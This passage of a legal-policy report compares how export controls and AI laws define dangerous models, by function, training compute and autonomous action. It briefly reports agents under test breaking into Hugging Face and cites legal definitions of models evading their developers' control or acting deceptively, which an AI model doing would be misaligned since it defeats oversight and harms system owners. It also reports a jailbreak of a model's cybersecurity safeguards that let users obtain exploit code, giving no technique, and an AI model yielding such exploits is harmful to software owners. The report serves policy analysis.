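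BIS received more than 260 comments on its 2015 draft, nearly all of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff regularly discuss software flaws with people abroad. BIS promised to rewrite the draft and never adopted the original version.

The United States then went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed on amendments in December 2017. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to the narrower phrase "command and control", since a defensive tool may need to communicate with malicious software to study it. They exempted ordinary software updates, and they removed vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. The disclosure exemption repaired a function-based definition by adding a test of purpose, since an exchange qualifies only if it is meant to resolve the flaw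 and involves the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair.

BIS issued its own version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. A licence exception lets companies send the tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover sanctioned countries such as Iran, or most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and Saudi Arabia. It also does not cover a sale if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. In practice, the functional definition now determines which products an exporter must check, and most cases depend on the customer and the intended use.

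The definition did cover the spyware that had prompted it. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold phone and computer spyware to police and intelligence services. In July 2015, an intruder leaked files that revealed customers in Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy had nevertheless given the company a general licence to export to dozens of countries, and revoked it in 2016. Better wording would not have changed Italy's decision to grant the licence.

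General AI models are harder to classify under these controls. An online shop's coding agent is not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, even if its model could write a working exploit on request. An agent whose scaffold is built to find flaws and break into networks probably is. So exporters need to check a specialised tool against the controls even if it is less capable than a general model that they do not need to check.

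### The EU's cyber-surveillance items

The EU kept the intrusion software entries and, in a regulation that took effect in September 2021, added a wider category called cyber-surveillance items. These are items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This wording describes a harm to people, so it does not cover the Boston researcher's program, which does no surveillance. It also does not cover a program that wipes a power company's computers.

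Some cyber-surveillance items are on the EU's control list. The regulation also has a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told, of a dangerous end use or end user. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that a buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

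A catch-all control handles new technology well because the export authority can stop a sale without amending a list. Suppose a firm sells a program that secretly maps a person's contacts from phone records, and no control list covers that kind of program. If an interior ministry tries to buy it to track down opposition members, the authority can still block the sale.

The rule works less well against an exporter who would rather not know how buyers will use its products. The duty to notify depends on what the exporter's own checks reveal, so a firm that asks few questions has little to report. The words "specially designed" also limit the rule. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines interpret them to mean that covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, though not necessarily the only one. Face-matching software made for stadium gates may therefore fall outside the rule,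 even if its maker learns that a buyer plans to use it to follow protesters.

US officials have a similar power. They can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The duty begins when the letter arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the government does not publish these letters and that they often come before a broader public rule. BIS, for example, used them on AI chips before it had published any threshold for the chips. Because the letters are unpublished, a recipient's competitors may not know about them.

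### The January 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first US export control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries.

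BIS worried about what a hostile government could do with the most advanced models, including developing weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. It used training compute as a proxy for capability because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, so nobody had to test whether a given model could write an exploit.

The rule did not cover published weights, or any closed model less powerful than the best published one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The reasoning was sound, because a government gains little by restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But the scope of the control would have depended on what other companies chose to publish. A Chinese laboratory could have removed the licence requirement for a group of American models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

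The rule controlled copies of the model but not remote use. It might have made it harder for a company to store its weights in an unsafe data centre abroad. A foreign customer could still have sent questions to the largest closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and the rule would not have stopped a customer from asking the model for attack code.

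Companies never had to comply with the threshold, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Officials had said they would not enforce the threshold, but it stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the rule in November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to chips.

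### The letter of 12 June 2026

The next US control on AI models applied to named models from one company. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This included access by any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee in the United States.

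The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company. Researchers had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", safeguards meant to limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. With those safeguards bypassed, a user could have the model find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

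Anthropic cut off every customer the same day, Americans included, because it could not identify which users were foreign persons at short notice. The order depended on legal status, and an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. A French engineer in Chicago on a work visa is a foreign person under US export rules, while an American on holiday in Paris is not. Business accounts are harder still, because a company may connect a model to an internal tool used by thousands of its staff, and Anthropic sees only the company's requests. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that even a request sent automatically by their own software could be covered by the order if a foreign colleague's work had triggered it.

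The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend this far. The regulations cover technology, defined as information required to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify that item. The letter also treated API access as a controlled release of the model. This contradicted BIS's earlier opinions on remote access, which were still on its website, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The letter also used a provision about particular countries' intelligence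 services to require a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about those services a factual basis.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the requirement on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic said that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Soon afterwards the department revoked the whole order, which had lasted less than four weeks. A Shenzhen city agency's trade bulletin of 6 July lists the revocation (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026).

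### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a limited group of customers Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. If a member of the public asked Fable to find a way into a bank's server, the safeguards should have blocked the request, but a bank's security team with access to Mythos could have got an answer.

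The two products' training compute is the same, so the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated them alike. Under a function-based definition, the result depends on what the law counts as the system. The model can write exploits. Fable as sold was not supposed to, but a jailbreak could make it behave more like Mythos. Fable falls outside the definition if "can do" means what a product does in normal use, but if it means what a determined user can make the product do, Fable is covered for as long as somebody knows a working jailbreak. By naming both products, the Commerce Department in effect assumed that Fable's safeguards could fail.

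The partial relaxation restored access to Mythos but not to Fable, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. But a known electricity company that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own network may well pose less danger than an anonymous member of the public with a jailbroken copy of Fable. The government was judging the model, the safeguards and the customer together, although the original order named only products.

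An order that restricts models by name also leaves competing models unrestricted. Anthropic said that the reported weaknesses were common to other AI models, and its own Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. If other companies' models could do the same work, an attacker could use those instead. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk that February. A published test that applied to every developer would have made that suspicion harder to sustain.

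Even the names were hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because a company's software may send a request to Fable without anyone there having chosen it. Anthropic could in principle also have sold the same model under a third name. The letter's exact wording, which the government had not published, would have determined whether it covered that product.

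### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their catalogue of export controls. The proposal is usually called Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted technologies, which exporters need permission to send abroad.

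The AI entries mix almost every kind of definition. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the thresholds from the draft's annex. Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), gives a commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation of the revision. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describes another entry, which covers agents for sensitive government work.

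| Technology | Proposed treatment | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Licence | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
| Advanced agents | Licence | Figures of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| AI chips | Licence | Designs at 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging |
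| Computing clusters | Licence | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence | The function; the spokesperson gave no number |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban | The function; the spokesperson gave no number |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Ban | The origin of the data |
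| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | The main use, together with a high level of performance |

Each of the three alternatives for large models can cover models that the others miss. DeepSeek's V3, which ranked among the world's leading models when it came out, has 671 billion parameters, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Its ranking would probably have covered it, though its parameter count and training compute would not.

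Unlike a fixed number, the ranking also adjusts automatically as models improve. But when a company signs a contract months before export, it cannot know what its position will be on the day. A rival's release could change that position, which may also depend on which evaluations officials regard as mainstream.

The agent thresholds are unusual because they describe the scaffold, and they are easy to get around. A developer could ship software that runs 59 agents at once and let the buyer change a setting to 60, much as a missile's buyer can fit a lighter warhead. The tool count depends on what counts as one tool. An agent with 200 narrow tools for checking invoices meets the threshold, while an agent whose only tool is the command line does not, even though it can run thousands of programs.

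Token Runner's summary leaves open whether an agent has to reach all three figures or just one. If one is enough, the shop's coding agent might need a licence whenever it can plan a repair in twenty steps. If an agent must reach all three, the entry covers large teams of agents but misses a single very capable one.

China's export controls distinguish between exporting a technology and selling a service in the opposite way from the American letter. According to Xie and Huang, the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company needs a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, though the licence is automatic in some cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud. It does not need a licence to offer the same model through an API, an app, a website or an online software service. The control on large models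 also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

The exemption for services fits poorly with one of the draft's stated aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wanted, among other things, to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. An attacker in another country does not need to own the model if he can get the code through an API. The ban on malicious code generation may stop a company from exporting the technology for a specialised malware-writing system, but the exemption keeps a general model available abroad even if it can do similar work. The draft therefore has much the same gap as the words "specially designed".

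The exemption makes more sense if the main purpose is to keep technical know-how in China. AsiaOne points out that the exemption could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The catalogue has served commercial ends before. CSET sees China's addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign of its confidence that it led the world in them. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

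The controls are also lenient on publication. They do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that future open-source releases can get automatic licences. A company would have to report a two-trillion-parameter model before publishing it, but the ministry describes the process as close to export on filing. Anyone in the world could then download the model, whereas the company would have needed an ordinary licence to sell it privately to one foreign bank. Publishing the model gives up far more control than selling it would, so the rules favour open research over containment.

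The public could comment until 15 November. When Token Runner checked the ministry's pages on 28 October, it found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. From the day the draft was published until a revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer, license or sell any listed technology abroad, even if the deal is already under way. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration is not a licence, and the ministry does not have to approve the deal. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

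### Which controls gave notice, and which reached the danger

Exporters could most easily tell whether a control applied to them when it used a numerical threshold. A developer chooses how many parameters its model will have and knows roughly, before training starts, how many operations the run will take. According to Wallstreetcn, the commerce ministry in Beijing made this argument for its own draft, saying that most of the new entries carry specific technical indicators that show companies where their obligations begin. The argument is fair for the parameter count but much weaker for the top-ten ranking and the two entries on hacking.

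Intrusion software also had a public definition, which companies had years to read, but it gave poor notice because security researchers could not tell whether it covered their daily work. Exemptions for named activities such as vulnerability disclosure later made this clearer. They took four years to negotiate, and models' hacking abilities can change a great deal in that time.

The letter to Anthropic gave the least notice and had the most immediate effect on the feared ability. Within a day, it closed off access over the internet, the route a foreign attacker would have used. It also interrupted service for every customer, including hospitals or banks that might have been using the model to repair their own software, and it restricted the ability only in one company's products.

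A published version of such a letter would probably serve exporters better. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could add them to a holding category of the control list for items that officials want to restrict quickly while they prepare a permanent rule. BIS used that category for AI software in January 2020. The entry covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the usual technique for recognising images, to analyse satellite pictures and other geographic data automatically. A program had to have four listed features, including a graphical interface for marking objects such as houses or vehicles.

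As soon as that entry was published, every developer could see how to avoid it, by removing the graphical interface or using a different kind of network. An entry on exploit-writing models would have the same problem if it described how the models work. If it instead described what they can do, BIS would have to choose a test and decide whether to run it with the safeguards on.

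## AI laws that define a model by its training compute

The US control on model weights and China's draft export catalogue both used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify models that exporters could not freely send abroad. The EU, California and New York also use training compute to decide which developers must manage the risks of their models at home.

### Counting the operations

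A computer predicts the next token by multiplying each of the model's parameters by a value and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training compute (C) is therefore about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

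Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 that US laws use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let a developer estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, at roughly 40% of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The results of the two methods differ by about 16%, and the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total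 is 1.1 × 10^25 could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the 10^25 threshold.

The six-operation formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek's V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Using its total parameter count for P gives 6 × 10^25 operations instead of about 3 × 10^24, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

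### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from high-risk uses such as hiring. It defines such a model by function, requiring it to show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission decided it could not list those tasks precisely, so its guidelines use compute as an indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

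Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, records that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after concluding that several of the small models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which the law was not meant to cover. Because compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, a small model can meet the threshold when a larger one does not. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, and falls short at 7.5 × 10^22.

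Whether a model meets the definition still ultimately depends on its function. The definition excludes a chess program trained with 10^24 operations but can include an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold. Cavello and colleagues point out that the Commission never explains what "competently" means, which leaves the borderline cases open.

The second threshold carries heavier duties. The current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the notice can be due before training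 begins. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence about the model, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a rebuttal would therefore succeed for both products or for neither.

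The standard for rebutting the presumption also changes over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model that could help someone write an exploit in 2024 can still do so in 2026, but its provider can now argue more strongly that it is no longer among the most advanced.

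### What goes into the total

The EU counts cumulative compute, so a developer has to decide which earlier work belongs to the model. The guidelines' main rules are these.

| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Training a separate model that scores its answers |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
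| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something |

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output. The larger model's training compute does not count toward the small model's total, though it would if the developer had copied the larger model's weights. This leaves a gap, but counting that compute would have been worse in some ways, because the law would then presume systemic risk in any model small enough to run on a phone that was distilled from a frontier model.

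### Designation for autonomy and tools

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, benchmark results and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", a phrase that also appears in *Recital 111*. The AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions for the Commission, says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". It adds that the Act has no separate category for AI agents because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

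This is the closest the EU comes to regulating a model because it can act. The test is an awkward fit because a model's tools come from the scaffold, which another company may have written. If an online shop connects a modest model to its payment system and a thousand other programs, the "tools it has access to" multiply even though the model's provider has changed nothing. Annex XIII sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not specify whose scaffold officials should examine.

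Individual designation gives a developer much less notice than a compute threshold does. But designation can cover a model that falls below the threshold, and a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

### California, New York and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, use the same figure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a national version.

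| Law | Compute line | Company-size test for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Introduced July 2026 |
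| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Introduced July 2026 |

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to hire an outside auditor every year. A licensed verification organisation would also assess very large developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said that tying coverage to development spending spares start-ups the paperwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

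The bill's revenue and spending tests measure whether a developer can afford to comply, not whether it has built something dangerous. A developer must meet both tests to count as "large", so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would not qualify. The bill adds up the figures of affiliated companies, so a rich parent company could not avoid the label by moving its research into a subsidiary.

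SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) as well as the original run. This improves on laws that count only the first stage of training, but it could produce odd results. Suppose a hospital takes a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few hours on medical notes. On a literal reading, the hospital's version may be a frontier model because the total includes the original run. The size tests would probably exempt the hospital from the heavier duties.

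### Catastrophic risk as a kind of conduct

These US texts use compute to decide who must act, and then describe much of the danger by function. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

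- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 has almost the same wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, notes that the draft left out the words "single incident". The draft also left deception out of the safety incidents that developers must report. The July bill restored both.

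The second item defines harmful autonomy by function and has the usual difficulty of such definitions. An agent built on a frontier model might break into a payment network and do $2 billion of damage after an employee approved a vague plan that morning. An approval that nobody thought about is presumably not "meaningful", but the bill's definitions do not explain the word.

The vagueness matters less here than it would in a scope provision, because a developer can tell from its training compute whether the law applies. A covered developer must plan for unsupervised attacks even if lawyers might disagree about whether a particular attack qualifies. In Kaplow's terms, the law uses a rule to define who is covered and a standard for much of what they must do. Other proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, make autonomous action part of the definition of scope.

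Under this arrangement, what a model does never matters if its training compute is below the threshold. If the model behind the payment attack took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer had no duty under the bill to plan for anything. Nor did the company that supplied the scaffold and the passwords, if it had trained no frontier model itself. The bill also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If a faulty scaffold repeated one harmless command ten thousand times, the model's developer would have a good argument that the model was not at fault.

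President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by whether they performed well at dangerous tasks, including evading human control through deception. A model could meet this definition even if it had safeguards. The order then used training compute to decide which developers had to report, as Cavello and colleagues describe. The threshold was 10^26 for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no lower threshold for narrow but hazardous models.

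### How far capability has drifted from compute

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach now would take 10^25 in about 27 months (3.3 halvings), and a fixed threshold between those two figures would no longer cover a model trained to that level.

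That average may be misleading for small models. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many individual improvements and found that most saved little compute. Most of the gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, small models have improved much more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests, and the capable models that the threshold misses are mainly those trained with large amounts of compute that still fall below it.

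Distillation can make a small model capable with much less training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 training examples, most of them with its R1 reasoning model, and used them to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a US mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the EU's threshold. The Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, but including it would have brought the small model barely closer to the threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of RAISE it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

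Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. DeepSeek took the base version of V3 and rewarded it for correct answers, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used for V3 itself. The EU and US compute totals both include such training, but an extra 4% seldom pushes a total over a legal threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's result suggests that a third is far too high for this kind of training, at least where answers are easy to mark.

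A weaker model can even use more training compute than a stronger one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A legal threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Training compute is used before a model is released, but a company can also have the finished model use more compute on each problem, by writing out more reasoning or making many attempts and choosing the best. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute at run time. Earlier that year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra run-time compute could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems,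 additional training compute was more effective.

Legal thresholds do not count computing at run time, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows in a survey of the EU, US and British rules. The paper suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough computing at run time, though this is an illustration and not a measurement. The o3 result suggests a limit, since using 172 times the computing raised the score by twelve percentage points. A government or a large criminal group might pay for that much computing for one attack, but most people would not pay for it for every question. A coding agent probably gains more from extra computing, because it can test each attempt and discard the failures.

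### The case for a cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using training compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and leaving evaluations and risk assessments to determine what the developer must do. They favor compute for this because it correlates with capability, a developer can estimate it early, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help check it. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy and that governments will have to update the thresholds.

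Compute thresholds are easy to apply because training at this scale is expensive. An H100 working at 40% of its peak would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $140 million, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. Nearly every software company can tell, without a lawyer or a test, that it has not spent that much on a training run.

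Training compute is harder to verify when a developer lies about it. An inspector can count the parameters in a model file, but the file does not record how many tokens the model was trained on. Evidence of the compute used is in chip logs, electricity bills and cloud contracts, most of which the developer or its suppliers hold.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, thinks even a limited use of compute thresholds is a mistake. In a 2024 paper, Hooker called them shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker also argues that more compute does not always bring more risk. Cavello and colleagues add that a threshold may encourage developers to tune their models to fall below it instead of making them safer.

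Later evidence mostly supports Hooker's factual claims. DeepSeek's R1 was among the world's best reasoning models in January 2025, yet V3, the model it was built on, used a third of the EU's threshold in training compute. Adding R1's reinforcement learning would not have brought the total up to the threshold. The threshold was also becoming over-inclusive. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10^25.

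This weakens the thresholds more than it weakens Heim and Koessler's conclusion, because a first filter can make mistakes if a later stage corrects them. In the EU's second stage, a provider can rebut the presumption and officials can designate a model that the threshold missed. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent of designation, so the developer of a model in R1's position would have no duties under them, however capable the model was.

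### Who can change the number

As ordinary models are trained with more compute, a fixed threshold covers more of them, which is a reason to raise it. But more efficient training also allows models below the threshold to have dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower it. Which reason matters more depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day or models that reach a fixed level of danger.

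The EU's concept of high-impact capabilities tracks the most advanced models, and the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold without new legislation, but it has been slow to do so. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, after other amendments to the Act had passed.

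The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California requires regular recommendations on whether to update its definitions, and that New York's law allows rulemaking. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official more direct power, but only to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official would have to review them at least every two years to decide whether an increase was warranted. Any change would need 180 days' notice.

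The official can raise the threshold but not lower it, which can conflict with the bill's own test for a good threshold. Under that test, the official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. If by 2029 a model trained with 10^25 operations can carry out an attack that needed 10^26 in 2026, the threshold would have to be lowered to meet the test, and Congress would have to pass a new law to do that.

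A power only to raise the compute threshold gives small developers some certainty, because officials could not bring them under the law by regulation. It also resembles the US export controls on computers in the 1990s, whose limits officials raised but never lowered.

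## Bills that define AI by autonomous action and tool use

Training compute measures how much work went into a model, but the danger also depends on what a system does once someone gives it passwords and leaves it running. In 2025 and 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills that describe such conduct directly, referring to systems that operate by themselves, hide their actions from monitors, break into computers or act through a customer's accounts. Several sponsors cited a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

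### The elements of autonomous action

"Autonomy" covers several different facts about a system, and a law can depend on any of them.

| Element | What an inspector would have to establish | The online shop's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action | Whether a person asked for it | A programmer started the task but none of the individual commands |
| Who chooses the tool | Whether a person specified that call to outside software | The model's output determined each call |
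| Authority | Which accounts, files and networks the system can use | The shop's code and its test server |
| Effects | What the system can change, and whether anyone can reverse it | Code files that staff can restore from a copy |
| Time unattended | How much the system does between checks by a person | Perhaps two hundred commands during a lunch break |

Whether a system acts without a request is a poor test by itself. A thermostat turns on the boiler without being asked, while a coding agent usually waits for an instruction, so a law based on this test would cover the thermostat and miss the agent. Drafters could count each command the agent runs as a separate action, but the law would then also cover any program that repeats a step until it works.

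Tool choice separates agents from older software more reliably than tool use does. A scripted office bot that copies invoice totals from emails into a spreadsheet runs other programs, but its author specified every call and the order. A coding agent's next call depends on what the model writes after it receives the latest error message, so nobody can list the calls in advance.

A definition based on self-initiated tool use still covers some very limited systems. A shop might give a customer service agent only two tools, one that issues a refund and one that passes the complaint to staff. The agent chooses between them, although a script with a single rule about the price could do much the same job. A chatbot with web search also chooses when to search and what to type, but it can only read. Its searches can still do some harm, such as sending a patient's name to another company, but few legislators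 would want to treat it like a program that can empty a bank account.

A system's authority and effects are more closely tied to the harm it might cause, and they are easier to check because a company's account settings usually record them. But they don't distinguish AI from other software, since a nightly backup script may also have access to every file a company owns.

Hours are the wrong unit for measuring autonomy, because a coding agent can run two hundred commands in three minutes and a backup script can run for ten years without anyone looking at it. The number of consequential actions between human checks would be a better measure, but a drafter would have to define "consequential", and a regulator would have to find a way to count such actions.

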